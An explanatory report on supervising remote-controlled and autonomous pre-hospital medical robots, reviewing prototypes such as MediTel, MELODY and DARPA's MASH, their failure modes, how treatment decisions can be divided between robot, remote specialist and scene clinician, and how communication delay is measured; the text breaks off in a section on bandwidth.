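# Supervising remote-controlled and autonomous medical robots before the patient reaches hospital

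## Robots that treat patients before hospital

Pre-hospital care is the assessment and treatment a patient receives at the scene of an injury or sudden illness and on the way to hospital. The clinician physically with the patient (the scene clinician) is a paramedic, a military medic or sometimes a doctor. Since at least the 2000s, engineers have been building robots that could do part of this work, either on their own or under the control of a clinician somewhere else (the remote specialist). They are doing so because some of the procedures that save injured people need skills the scene clinician does not have, and because some patients are in places where no clinician can safely go.

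### Why minutes matter

In a call for robot medics, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) described uncontrolled bleeding as the leading cause of potentially survivable death before hospital among both soldiers and civilians (Military Times, *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*, 2026). A person with a torn large artery can bleed to death in a few minutes. A blocked airway leaves about as little time, because brain cells begin to die after roughly four to six minutes without oxygen.

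A collapsed lung can develop more slowly and be harder to recognize. In a tension pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall with each breath and cannot get out. The pressure flattens the lung, then squeezes the heart and large veins until too little blood returns to the heart. A needle or tube through the chest wall lets the air out, and the patient may recover quickly.

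Military doctors use the term "golden hour" for the principle that a wounded soldier's chances improve greatly with advanced care within 60 minutes. This is a rule of thumb for casualties in general, and someone with a blocked airway needs help much sooner. Derek Paley, who leads a rescue-robot team at the University of Maryland, told Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, that certain patients live if a medic reaches them within ten minutes and otherwise die. In Ukraine, even evacuation within an hour is no longer feasible. Drones have made evacuation by armoured vehicle practically impossible, according to the army's chief surgeon in Euromaidan Press' *The death of the golden hour* (2025). Three wounded soldiers waited more than a month near the front before robots fetched them.

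### How a scene differs from an operating theatre

Medics at the scene may lack the still patient, good light, anaesthetist and medical history that a surgeon has in an operating theatre. There may also be too few of them. In a Maryland exercise that Tucker watched, two medics had two dozen casualties to treat. One was about to put a tourniquet on a manikin's severed arm when blood spurted from its thigh, and he plugged the second wound with a finger.

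Clinicians at the scene seldom know the patient's medications or allergies. The ambulance brakes and sways, and the patient may shiver or pull away from pain. Gulf News' *LifeBot unveils medical command network at Abu Dhabi military medicine congress* describes a scenario a company used to sell its remote-advice system, in which one medic kneels by a patient at night, the specialist is hundreds of kilometres away, and the mobile signal comes and goes. The product did not include a robot, but anyone planning a robot for the roadside should plan for roughly these conditions.

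The most important difference between hospital telesurgery trials and roadside treatment is what happens when the robot fails. In the hospital trials, a surgical team waits beside the patient and can finish the procedure by hand. A robot is sent to a roadside because nobody there can do the procedure, so nobody can take over if it fails.

### Three ways to control a robot

In tele-operation, a robot copies a distant operator's movements in real time. MediTel, which its makers describe in the University of Sheffield's *New robot medics to go where doctors can't*, is a tele-operated vehicle with two robotic arms that a doctor controls through virtual reality. The operator makes every decision and controls every movement, so the robot's performance depends on the quality of the connection.

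Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task itself while a person watches and can approve, correct or stop it. A European project, iMEDCAP, demonstrated such a system on a dummy in Estonia on 12 June 2026. A tracked vehicle carries the casualty in a box, where robotic arms on a rail bring an auto-injector, or a device for relieving a tension pneumothorax, to the right spot on the body. A remote specialist must start or confirm every invasive procedure, according to *The future of tactical casualty evacuation* by the German armed forces (Bundeswehr).

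The consortium's release, which appears in Drones' *Autonomous Medical Evacuation Demonstration*, calls the whole chain "fully autonomous". That label fits the driving better than the medical care. According to the Bundeswehr, trained staff flew the search drones by remote control. Jänig (2026), one of the project's doctors, adds in the slides for *Unmanned Autonomous Systems in the Context of Medical Evacuation during LSCO* that people still have to load and unload the casualty, and rates the result as a proof of concept.

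A fully autonomous machine chooses and acts without anyone approving each step. The clearest example in pre-hospital care is the fully automatic defibrillator, though it is hardly a robot. It reads the heart's rhythm through two pads and, if a shock could correct it, delivers the shock without anyone pressing a button. The more common semi-automatic kind delivers the shock only when someone presses a button, which makes it a simple form of supervised autonomy. Fully autonomous treatment of wounds is still a goal. The competition described on DARPA's *Surgical* page offers $3.5 million in prizes for robots that would first assist in trauma surgery and eventually perform it independently.

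### What the prototypes have done

The Trauma Pod, an earlier DARPA project, combined remote and autonomous control. *Trauma Pod* (2009) describes a surgical cell in which the patient was the only human. A surgeon outside the cell tele-operated the surgical robot, while other robotic arms worked autonomously as nurses, changing its tools and delivering supplies at least as fast as human nurses do. The system also counted every item and recorded the procedure. The cell included X-ray equipment for diagnosis and for guiding the surgeon.

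The patient, though, was a phantom, an artificial body made for testing, which does not go into shock or move in response to pain. The speed comparison covers the nurses' work but not the surgery, which humans controlled throughout. The designers wanted a system that an army could deploy quickly to treat soldiers who would otherwise die before reaching a combat hospital. Selected procedures on a phantom are weak evidence that the system could do this.

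MediTel is smaller and less ambitious, but it has been tested in the field as well as the laboratory, on a model patient. Engineers at Sheffield built it in nine months, and it was announced in July 2023 (Medical Xpress, 2023). Within 20 minutes, a remote operator can use it to take a casualty's temperature, blood pressure and heart rate, press on the abdomen to feel for signs of injury (palpation), and give pain relief with an auto-injector.

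Twenty minutes is a long time for someone who is bleeding heavily, and nothing on that list stops bleeding, opens an airway or releases trapped air from the chest. The auto-injector is also one of the easiest needles to use, because a spring drives it to a fixed depth in a large muscle and the operator only has to press it against roughly the right place. Palpation is harder to judge from these tests, because much of what a doctor learns from it comes from the patient's flinch, which a model cannot reproduce.

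The University of Sheffield AMRC's *Novel robot to prioritise human safety in high-risk environments* (2025) describes MediTel's successor, the £1.6 million Remote Embodied Action and Control Hub (REACH). It is intended mainly for bomb disposal and chemical, radiological or nuclear sites rather than medical care. The operator will wear touch-sensing gloves and control a robot with five-fingered hands. David King, who leads REACH and co-led MediTel, says operators of today's remote robots cannot feel what they touch or see clearly, which makes simple tasks difficult and dangerous. In response to feedback from the MediTel trials, the new design also reduces the operator's mental and physical load.

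The most carefully measured experiment comes from a hospital setting. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) removed the gallbladders of two live, anaesthetised pigs with a tele-operated Unitree G1, a small, commercially available humanoid robot. Their study, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, appeared in *Nature* in July. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* gives the robot's weight as 60 pounds, against some 1,800 for a purpose-built surgical system, which helps explain why its makers talk about search and rescue.

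Both operations succeeded, and the surgeon's time at the controls fell from 56 minutes in the first pig to 32 in the second. The second animal had a minor bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. But people did a great deal of the work:

- Surgeons made the openings in the abdomen and set up the instruments.
- A surgeon or clinical fellow at the bedside held the camera, drew tissue aside and cleaned the lens for almost all of both operations. (The university's release describes one operation by two robots side by side; in the paper, a second humanoid helped only briefly, in the first case.)
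- The team clipped the duct and tied off the artery by conventional keyhole surgery, for want of a clip applier that the robot could use.

The team also had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second. The pigs' breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base kept shifting the points around which the instruments had to pivot. In a moving ambulance, these shifts would be larger and constant.

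In bench tests, the instrument tip strayed by 1.3 mm from a straight line but by about 10 mm from a circle 80 mm across. Clinical surgical robots manage around 1 mm. The robot's hand lagged the surgeon's by about 156 milliseconds. That figure excludes the time the video took to reach the surgeon's headset, so the total delay between moving a hand and seeing the effect must have been longer. The delay was also measured without a long-distance link. Four people who had worked on the operations rated the system's clinical readiness at 2.5 out of 5.

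The pig experiments show that a cheap general-purpose robot can do delicate work on living tissue when surrounded by experts, but not that it can help an injured patient whom no surgeon can reach. Humanoids have trouble outdoors even without a medical task. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Military Times, 2026) reports that one winning team's robot walked through woods and over gravel under remote control, tried to shovel dirt into a bucket, and then collapsed and was taken away on a gurney.

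### Four tasks, and three ways to fail at each

Four example tasks cover much of what a treating robot might do: moving an ultrasound probe, inserting a needle, holding pressure or a clamp on a bleeding vessel, and infusing blood or drugs. In each task, the robot can make the wrong movement, make the right one too late, or stop partway. Nobody seems to have measured the resulting harm in patients treated before hospital, so comparing the tasks has to rely on anatomy and on the harm caused when people make the same errors.

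**The ultrasound probe** is the least dangerous when control fails. Most patients travel without a scan, though some crews carry hand-held scanners, so an engineer at the University of Maryland overstates slightly in calling internal bleeding undetectable with the methods available in an ambulance. A wrong movement can press the probe too hard, which hurts and can do damage over broken ribs, but it is more likely to cause harm by producing a poor image that leads somebody to wrongly rule out a bleed. Late movement makes the search slow and clumsy. If the probe stops moving and stops pressing, the patient is no worse off than without the robot.

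**Inserting a needle** leaves much less room for error. TUM's *Robot treats injured people in flight* (2025) presents a module from the iMEDCAP project that relieves a tension pneumothorax. A needle used for this can hit the lung, a blood vessel or, in a bad case, the heart. The tip keeps advancing until the operator's command to halt arrives, so a longer delay means a deeper puncture. Stopping halfway leaves the needle in the patient, where the tip cuts tissue if the chest moves and the needle does not. Pulling it out may not solve the problem either, because the trapped air is still there.

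Stopping needs the closest scrutiny when a robot is pressing on a bleeding vessel, because the robot could either let go or freeze in place. Letting go allows the bleeding to start again, perhaps fatally. Freezing while still pressing keeps the patient alive for the time being, but tissue without blood slowly dies. A doctor who volunteers in Ukraine told Euromaidan Press that many of the wounded lost limbs mainly because late evacuation meant tourniquets were left on too long. A wrong movement may crush a nerve or press beside the vessel while blood collects out of sight, and the patient loses blood for every second that a movement is late.

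**Infusion** involves almost no visible movement, only a change in the pump's rate. Too much fluid can raise the blood pressure enough to dislodge a fresh clot, and it dilutes the blood, making it harder for another clot to form. Too little leaves the patient in shock. Delay is a less obvious danger, because the controller or doctor is correcting a blood pressure that has already changed, and overshoots. A patient may tolerate a stopped saline drip for some time, but if a drug that is holding up the blood pressure stops, the pressure can fall within minutes. The ReFit system, described in Pitt School of Medicine's *Pitt Event Hosts AI, Defense and Critical Care Experts*, uses closed-loop treatment, in which a controller adjusts the dose from the patient's own measurements. It has so far reached animal tests.

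An engineer used to factory robots, where the emergency stop is usually the safe answer, would get only the first of these right.

### How far use has come

As of late November 2026, searches have found no robot treating a real patient at a scene. If one exists, it is most likely an ambulance ultrasound robot. Robohub's *Remote internal imaging robot helps doctors in emergency situations* (2013) describes a remote-controlled scanner for ambulances that a group at Waseda University in Japan was developing. The US Food and Drug Administration has granted a robotic ultrasound device its Breakthrough Device Designation, according to Air Force Medicine's *Combat casualty care technology receives FDA breakthrough designation for the 'AI-GUIDE'* (2026). The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not authorize sale of the device.

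Robots today carry the wounded rather than treat them, and even that is rare. Soldiers quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* said ground robots account for at most 0.3% of Ukraine's medical evacuations. Most casualties still leave on foot or by armoured vehicle, car, quad bike or motorcycle, according to Інше ТВ's *Україна першою у світі вивела на фронт робота під керуванням ШІ* (2026). Ukrainian forces logged 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, but that count combines evacuations with supply runs.

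Robots have made more progress in finding and assessing casualties than in treating them, though only in exercises. In November, a University of Maryland team won the final of DARPA's Triage Challenge, in which drones and robot dogs searched staged disasters full of actors and manikins (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*). Medics working with the robots found every casualty, while those without them found about half. The team steered by hand for almost 40% of each run, according to UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, and DARPA's programme manager wants the software checked against data from real trauma patients. The robots measured pulse and breathing from a distance, and the first-round rules, in DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*, had kept them at least a metre from every casualty.

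Buyers are still describing the treatment robots they want. In its May 2026 call, DARPA asks for small robots that could join to form a tourniquet or inject drugs, and it accepts a laboratory or manikin demonstration for the first phase. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is also moving from assessing a scene towards supervised help for medics, using manikins as casualties.

Ambulance crews already trust some machines to treat patients, including defibrillators and mechanical chest-compression devices. A chest-compression device uses a piston or band to push on the breastbone of someone in cardiac arrest, at a set rate and depth, for as long as the battery lasts. A person positions the device, and it repeats one movement at that spot. If it breaks down, the crew unstraps it and goes back to pushing by hand, which any of them can do.

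## Dividing decisions between the robot, the remote specialist and the person at the scene

A chest-compression device can push on its own because a person has already made the difficult decisions by finding that the heart has stopped and judging that compressions are worth giving. Robots that scan, puncture or clamp leave more decisions open, so whoever runs one has to settle in advance who makes each of them.

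### Six decisions behind one needle

Relieving a tension pneumothorax looks like a single act, but it involves at least six decisions:

1. Is there an injury? The patient may be short of breath because of trapped air, blood in the chest or fear.
2. Should anyone treat it now? A patient who is coping, five minutes from a hospital, may be better off without the needle.
3. By which method? A needle is quick but can kink or block. A cut and a tube take longer and tend to work more reliably.
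4. Where exactly? People do sometimes pick the wrong side of the chest, and an artery runs under each rib.
5. How should the needle move (its angle, speed and force)?
6. When should it stop? The signal could be escaping air, a set depth or a patient who is getting worse.

The scene clinician can watch the patient breathe and ask what happened. The remote specialist may have treated hundreds of similar patients but sees this one through a camera. A robot with an ultrasound probe can measure the thickness of the chest wall, hold a needle steadier than a person can, and react to rising force within milliseconds. A sensible rule is to give each decision to the person or robot that has the information and skill to make it in time. If none of the three does, the system has a gap that improvements elsewhere will not fix.

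*Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) divides surgery more coarsely, into gathering information, making a plan and carrying it out. Orthopaedic robots were among the first to automate cutting, because bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. An abdomen filling with blood changes shape, so a robot working there has to keep revising its plan, and a specialist who approved the original plan has not necessarily approved the revisions.

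### What a single level of autonomy hides

The scale that people in medical robotics quote most often comes from a 2017 article in *Science Robotics* by Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues. It has six levels:

- Level 0, no autonomy: the robot only follows the operator's commands.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the operator stays in continuous control, while the robot guides or limits the movement.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the robot carries out a task, such as a row of stitches, that the operator has chosen and started.
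- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot proposes ways of doing the task, a person selects or approves one, and the robot carries it out.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot performs an entire procedure without a human.

The decision to treat passes from a person to the robot between level 3 and level 4. This report uses "supervised autonomy" for levels 2 to 4, so readers cannot tell from the term alone who made that decision.

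IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission on autonomy in medical electrical equipment, divides autonomy into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and executing it. A machine can do one of these entirely by itself and have no part in another. This division is useful to someone assessing a robot because the functions the machine performs can differ for each of the six decisions.

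A single number leaves out much about how existing robots divide the work. In *Medical Robotics for Ultrasound Imaging*, von Haxthausen, Böttger and colleagues (2021) used a different scale, with nine levels, to rate ultrasound robots on acquiring images of a chosen region, including the first placement of the probe. MELODY and ReMeDi both received level two, although MELODY needs a human assistant to place it on the body and ReMeDi, which has a seven-jointed arm, does not. TOURS received level one, even though it divides the work between assistant and expert in much the same way as MELODY.

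A single label for the whole machine is even less accurate when the system has several robots. Yip and Das list the Trauma Pod under direct control, which describes the surgeon's robot but not the arms that changed its tools automatically.

### MELODY: an assistant places the probe and an expert turns it

MELODY is a probe holder with a force sensor. An assistant beside the patient moves it to roughly the right part of the body. The remote expert then tilts and rotates the probe by moving a hand-held control that pushes back when the probe meets resistance.

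The person at the scene places the device below the ribs, which almost anyone can do when asked. Finding the angle at which a thin black line of blood appears between the liver and kidney takes training, so the remote specialist does this part. Because the person at the scene positions the device, the robot doesn't need a long arm that would have to swing over an injured patient.

The assistant at the scene has to come back and move the holder several times, because the standard emergency scan for internal bleeding (the FAST examination) looks at the heart, both flanks and the pelvis. That may be too much to ask at a crash with one paramedic and a patient who also needs an airway.

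MELODY has been used on more patients than most medical robots outside the operating theatre. Von Haxthausen and colleagues count over 300, in examinations of the heart, abdomen, pelvis, blood vessels and unborn babies. This is good evidence that the division of labour works, but weak evidence that the robot would work at a roadside, because a patient lying still for a heart scan is much easier to examine than one on a stretcher in a moving ambulance.

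### ATRACT: software assesses and a medic decides

ATRACT, a British research system, is intended to sort casualties into low, mild and severe injury and leave a human to decide how to respond. It would combine video from a drone overhead with data from a sensor on each soldier's chest, which sends heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement to a base station up to 300 yards away.

The published tests fall far short of that. Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, filmed healthy young cadets acting out six behaviours. Four represented injury (a hurt arm, a hurt head, limping, and walking then collapsing) and two represented no injury (crawling and running). The best versions of the software recognized the acted behaviour 85.7% of the time, but the paper reports no score for triage.

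Video alone scored 71.4%. The four body signals together scored 57.1%, no better than posture alone. Heart rate alone scored 25.6%, compared with about 17% for guessing among six behaviours. Nearly all the scores are multiples of one-seventh. The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but these scores could come from as few as seven clips, in which case 71.4% and 85.7% would differ by only one clip.

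The vital signs are another problem. No cadet was bleeding, so Ahmad and colleagues trained a generative model on records from about 90 intensive-care patients and used it to alter the cadets' readings. An acted arm injury received the signs of bleeding, and an acted collapse those of cardiac arrest. This raised the score of the team's own small network from 71.4% to 85.7%. But the generative model has to be given the acted injury before it can alter the readings, so the altered readings contain information about the answer. Real patients' vital signs match their injuries less reliably, since many people with arm injuries are not in shock.

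The choice of behaviours matters too. Crawling counts as uninjured, although a soldier with a shattered leg may well crawl. The six behaviours don't include already lying motionless when the drone arrives, and a medic would most want to know about a casualty in that state.

Some of the mistakes would have worse consequences than others. The small network mistook the arm injury for a collapse, which could send a medic to the wrong person first. A larger network with the same overall score mistook the head injury for an arm injury, which could leave someone with a swelling brain waiting. A medic watching a screen from behind cover has little chance of catching either error. The team produced heat maps of the parts of the picture that influenced the software, and one showed that the small network's error on the arm injury was based partly on the background. Such a map can help an engineer but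 probably not a medic with a dozen casualties.

A person should still make the decision here. A wrong ranking wastes time, but the medic can correct it on reaching the patient. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends on the medic's willingness to distrust the ranking.

### MASH: the machine decides and a medic assists

DARPA's MASH programme reverses this division. Its call for proposals, *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025), offers about $32.4 million for robots that find and stop bleeding in the abdomen and pelvis, where a tourniquet cannot reach. The robot must locate the bleed, decide whether to treat it and choose how. The medic positions the robot, changes its instruments, gives blood and fluids, and moves an external sensor over the body if the design includes one.

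DARPA refuses any design that needs the medic to make medical decisions. According to the answers to bidders in its *MASH*, the medic may report how the injury happened and where the wound is, which the software may use as a first guess, but may not choose the procedure or decide how to steer a device through a blood vessel.

Today, a medic at a forward aid post can examine the patient and sometimes use a hand-held ultrasound scanner, which can show blood in the belly but not its source. Blocking the body's main artery from inside takes advanced training and can last less than 90 minutes before vital organs risk permanent damage, far short of the 48 hours DARPA wants.

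To make the problem manageable, DARPA assumes that someone has already identified the casualty as probably bleeding internally and that someone can provide access through a blood vessel or a tube in the abdominal wall. It treats people who would bleed to death within 30 minutes as beyond saving. The programme excludes chest bleeding, spilled bowel contents and automated fluid treatment. It also excludes human trials, new robots, instruments or sensors, treatment by drugs alone, and any method that requires the medic to watch the patient continuously afterwards.

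The assumption about access leaves out the decision to open the body. DARPA allows a system to detect bleeding from outside, but a system that detects it from inside needs an opening before the machine has determined whether there is anything to treat. DARPA plans a separate study of what a medic would need to make that opening.

The first phase lasts 24 months. Teams spend the first year on detecting bleeds and the second on locating them, moving instruments to them and showing that the instruments work. In the second phase, which lasts 12 months, teams join these steps into one procedure. At the end of each phase, government testers examine each team's system on large animals and check the results against CT scans that the team cannot see.

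| What DARPA measures | End of first phase | End of second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a bleed | Positive and negative results each correct more than 90% of the time | More than 95% |
| Locating it | Right vessel or organ more than 90% of the time; position within 1 cm and never downstream of the bleed | No separate measure |
| Searching and reaching | Inspection in under 1 hour; instrument reaches all key regions in under 1 hour | No separate measure |
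| Stopping it | Instrument stops the bleeding after a person has positioned it | Robot stops the bleeding within 1 hour; blood loss stays below 30% of total volume for 48 hours |

A detection score of 95% doesn't show how often a positive or negative result is right, because that also depends on how many of the tested casualties are bleeding. Suppose a machine recognizes 95% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of people without one. If half the casualties are bleeding, its positive and negative results are both right 95% of the time. In the wars after 2001, however, slightly more than 10% of those evacuated with suspected torso bleeding turned out not to have it. If nine in ten casualties are bleeding, the machine's negative results are right only 68% of the time, and the other people it clears are bleeding internally. DARPA hopes to use negative results to send soldiers back to duty, but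 the testers would need to report the mix of injured and uninjured animals before anyone could rely on those results.

The one-hour limit is also generous. In the test injuries, DARPA expects a loss of about 20% of blood volume at one hour, so a robot that used the full hour would still have a margin of about another 10% of blood volume. And a casualty who would die after 45 minutes counts as salvageable but could die before the robot's time runs out.

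Even complete success in DARPA's program would not show whether the system works at the roadside, because teams only have to build a machine that works in a laboratory, and the portable version would remain a design. A separate government study will look at survival. DARPA requires level 5, or full autonomy, but the system cannot start without a medic, so that label is somewhat doubtful.

Soha's *Robot y tế MASH của DARPA giúp tự khâu vết thương*, a Vietnamese news report from February 2026, gave summer 2026 as the planned start. It is unclear which teams, if any, have won contracts; DARPA's programme page named none in June.

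A separate call, DARPA's *Medical Swarm Robotics for Extraction and Life-Saving Interventions*, which closed on 3 June 2026, was for small robots that work without a medic and can join together to form a tourniquet or inject drugs. It concerns casualties who cannot treat themselves and have nobody near them, so the robots would have to find the wound on their own. A design may place a needle in the bone marrow instead of injecting a drug. After 18 months of the second phase, a prototype must move or splint a casualty and perform one treatment task, using animals, fluid-filled cadavers or realistic phantoms.

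Deciding to put a tourniquet on a leg that is spurting blood is easier to automate than deciding to clamp an artery in the abdomen. The injury is visible, the treatment is standard, and somebody can remove the tourniquet later. But according to DARPA's MASH document, a tourniquet usually creates a serious risk of amputation in under two hours, and the swarm is meant for places that people may not reach by then. Choosing a drug for an unconscious patient with unknown allergies is even harder to automate.

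### Who should decide to treat?

Deciding whether to treat takes more than a diagnosis. Let *p* be the probability that the injury is present, *B* the gain in survival from treating a patient who has it, and *H* the loss from treating one who does not. Treatment does more good than harm when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

In a hypothetical example, a procedure saves 30 of every 100 patients who are bleeding and kills 5 of every 100 who are not. It is worth doing if the probability of bleeding is above 5/35, or 14%. If a surgeon is 15 minutes away and the robot's treatment would save only 2 more of every 100 bleeding patients than waiting for the surgeon, the threshold rises to 5/7, or 71%.

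A robot may become very good at estimating *p*, but *B* depends on whether the helicopter is coming, how much blood is left and who else needs it. The scene clinician or the people organizing transport have that information. A robot that decides whether to treat without it will treat the wrong patients even when its diagnoses are correct.

The case for handing the decision to the robot is strongest where no specialist can answer. DVIDS, the US military's media service, lists degraded communications and contested airspace among the reasons why future casualties may not reach surgery within an hour. If the link is too poor for steady steering commands, the robot may still be able to send a few still images and a proposed plan, and get back a yes or no from a specialist. A poor link is therefore a good reason to let the robot move by itself, but a much weaker reason to let it decide on treatment.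 With no link at all, the alternative to the robot's decision may be no treatment, so a patient with a torn spleen who will not reach a surgeon for a day has little to lose from an imperfect machine.

Large numbers of casualties are a weaker argument for robot autonomy than they first seem. If one robot may need an hour per patient and there are 20 wounded, the most important decision is who gets the robot. MASH leaves that decision to people, though machines can help. In the final of DARPA's Triage Challenge, the winning robots and medics identified three casualties who had seemed stable but were getting worse from simulated internal bleeding, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*. One specialist could also approve plans for several robots in turn, as long as requests don't arrive faster than the specialist can read them.

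The opposing risk is misdiagnosis. A software fault can harm more people than one medic's poor judgement because it can affect patients everywhere the robot is in use.

In an emergency, clinicians can generally treat unconscious patients without asking for consent. A conscious adult can refuse treatment, so someone at the scene has to ask, but the tasks that DARPA gives the medic do not include this.

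The biggest problem with MASH's division of decisions seems to be responsibility. The medic sets up the robot and may be the only other person in the room, but has no say in the treatment, so it would be unreasonable to blame the medic if the robot clamps the wrong artery. Whoever is responsible for a decision needs the knowledge to make it and the power to choose differently. A "confirm" button would not help much, because a medic who cannot interpret the evidence will either press it every time or delay treatment for no good reason.

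That points to the doctors who set the conditions under which the robot may treat, the manufacturer who claims that it can recognize those conditions, and the service that sends it out. Ambulance crews already work under standing orders of this kind, and a fully automatic defibrillator in effect carries one out. This arrangement only works if someone can later reconstruct what happened. DARPA does not require a MASH system to document the procedure it performs. That seems a plain mistake, since the surgeon who operates on the patient two days later needs the record as much as any investigator does.

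On balance, a specialist should decide whether to treat whenever one can answer in time. A robot should make that decision only under standing orders, for an injury it can measure itself, when no specialist can be reached and waiting is likely to kill the patient. In either case, the clinician at the scene should be able to refuse or halt treatment for reasons that need no surgical training: the patient says no, it is the wrong patient, something is visibly going wrong, or the helicopter has landed.

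### When a video call would do

If a paramedic is kneeling by the patient with both hands free, a specialist could simply tell the paramedic where to put the probe. Shi and Rosario (2023), in *Paramedic-Performed Prehospital Tele-Ultrasound*, found ten articles on remote help with ultrasound by paramedics, published from 2010 to 2021. They describe three ways of doing it:

| Approach | Who moves the probe | Paramedic's ultrasound training | Main drawback |
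|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Remote physician, after the paramedic attaches the robot | 20 minutes or less | Most expensive in equipment and staff; hard to reproduce |
| Live guidance | Paramedic, following spoken instructions | 20 minutes or less | Needs clear speech and shared terms for each movement |
| Remote reading | Paramedic, alone | 2 to 12 hours | Needs a physician free to read the images |

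Once the robot is in place, the paramedic's hands are free to go back to the airway or the bleeding, but using the robot requires no less training than live guidance.

In the studies that timed them, paramedics took less than five minutes on average to scan, but every study of live guidance used healthy volunteers, a stationary setting and a reliable connection. Only three of the ten articles involved patients before they reached hospital, and their results disagree. Becker and colleagues had proposed four tests of feasibility, each to be met more than 80% of the time: crews obtain images, experts can interpret them, transmission works and the findings match the hospital's diagnosis. Their results met none of these. In another study, by Morchel and colleagues, technicians with minimal training produced images about as good as those of hospital physicians. Shi and Rosario call most of the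 studies small and highly prone to bias, and do not consider feasibility settled.

This evidence for video guidance is weak, but the evidence for the robots in the same review is no stronger. Guidance is cheaper, and if it fails, the paramedic is still with the patient and still has the probe, so it is the obvious thing to try first for a scan. It may not work as well for the other tasks. A specialist can talk someone through tilting a probe several times until the picture improves, but a needle near the heart allows fewer attempts, and spoken corrections arrive late. A robot makes sense when no one is there to help, when everyone there is busy, or when the movement is too exact to describe in words.

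### A division for the four example tasks

The table applies when a clinician is beside the patient at the scene and a remote specialist can answer in time. It follows from the arguments above and is a starting point for testing. "Robot" includes an infusion pump and its controller.

| Decision | Moving an ultrasound probe | Inserting a needle into the chest | Pressing or clamping a vessel | Infusing blood or drugs |
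|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an injury? | Specialist, from the images | Specialist, from the scan and the scene clinician's examination | Scene clinician if the bleeding is visible; specialist if it is internal | Scene clinician and specialist together |
| Should anyone treat it? | Scene clinician decides whether a scan is worth the time | Specialist | Scene clinician for a limb; specialist for internal bleeding; robot only under standing orders if nobody can answer | Specialist, or scene clinician under standing orders |
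| By which method? | Specialist chooses the views | Specialist | Scene clinician for a limb; specialist for internal bleeding | Specialist chooses the fluid or drug, the target and the maximum dose |
| Where exactly? | Scene clinician places the probe; specialist refines | Robot proposes; specialist confirms | Robot proposes; scene clinician confirms on a limb, specialist inside the body | Scene clinician places and checks the line |
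| How to move? | Specialist steers; robot limits the force | Robot | Robot | Robot adjusts the rate within the specialist's limits |
| When to stop? | Specialist, when the images are good enough; robot at its force limit | Robot at the set depth or force; specialist judges whether the air is out | Specialist decides when to release; robot does not let go by itself | Robot at the maximum dose; specialist ends the treatment |

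## Choosing the communication link and measuring its delay

A specialist who steers an ultrasound probe needs a continuous picture and a quick response, while one who only approves a robot's plan can use a much poorer link. Planners therefore need to know how well their link performs before they decide how much control to give the specialist.

### Where the delay comes from

The total delay between a hand movement and its visible effect builds up in seven steps:

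1. The console reads the position of the operator's hand and packs it into a message.
2. The network carries the message to the robot.
3. The robot's controller works out the joint movements, and the motors respond.
4. The camera captures the next frame.
5. An encoder compresses the video.
6. The network carries the video back.
7. A decoder unpacks the video, and the screen displays it.

Announcements of remote operations tend to quote the network round-trip time, which covers only the two network steps and can be a small part of the total delay. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* (Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which 12 surgeons used a robot to move bars and pull a string over commercial fibre between two hospitals 150 km apart. The network round trip averaged 4 milliseconds (ms) on a line with guaranteed bandwidth and 10 ms on a cheaper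 line without the guarantee. Video took 92 ms to get from camera to screen on the first line and 95 ms on the second. The camera and monitor took 29 ms of this, and compressing and decompressing the video took 61 ms, which left about 2 ms for the network on the guaranteed line. The team could not measure the delay on the command side, so the total delay was longer than 92 ms by an unknown amount.

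Commands can be delayed more than video. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports tests of a stationary, remotely driven vehicle on a commercial 5G network. The median delay was 311 ms for commands, 190 ms from camera to screen and 498 ms for the whole loop. A surgical robot may well respond faster than a car's steering, but the humanoid that operated on pigs lagged its surgeon's hand by 156 ms without any long-distance link. Adding the Japanese video path would bring the total to about 250 ms, and almost none of it would come from the network.

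Using the wrong measure of delay can change whether a system is judged safe. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the round-trip time of a remotely driven vehicle seemed short enough for moderate to high speeds, but the delay from camera to screen was short enough only for low speeds.

Distance accounts for more of the delay on long routes. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so each 100 km of cable adds about 1 ms to the round trip. A randomized trial from January 2026, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, measured mean round trips of 20.1 ms over 1,000 km and 47.5 ms over 2,800 km, with an average of at most 1.5 video frames lost per operation. For operations between Asia and the Middle East, *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* gives a mean delay of 164 ms for a round trip of 28,000 km. Travel through the fibre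 would take about 140 ms of that.

Some published delay figures are hard to interpret. EMJ's *Robotic Telesurgery Advances Bariatric Care* describes an operation in Brazil over 3,200 km with a delay below 35 ms. A round trip over that distance in fibre takes 32 ms before any equipment delay, so the reported delay may well be one-way. All these surgical measurements come from fixed links between prepared sites, and no comparable link is available at a roadside.

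### When the bandwidth runs short

A link with low delay can still degrade the picture. Akasaka, Hakamada and colleagues (2022) tested this at the same two Japanese hospitals in *Impact of the suboptimal communication network environment on telerobotic surgery performance*. Thirteen surgical residents stitched a model intestine by remote control, once over a 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) line and once over the same line limited to 3 megabits per second (Mbps). About half used the fast line first.

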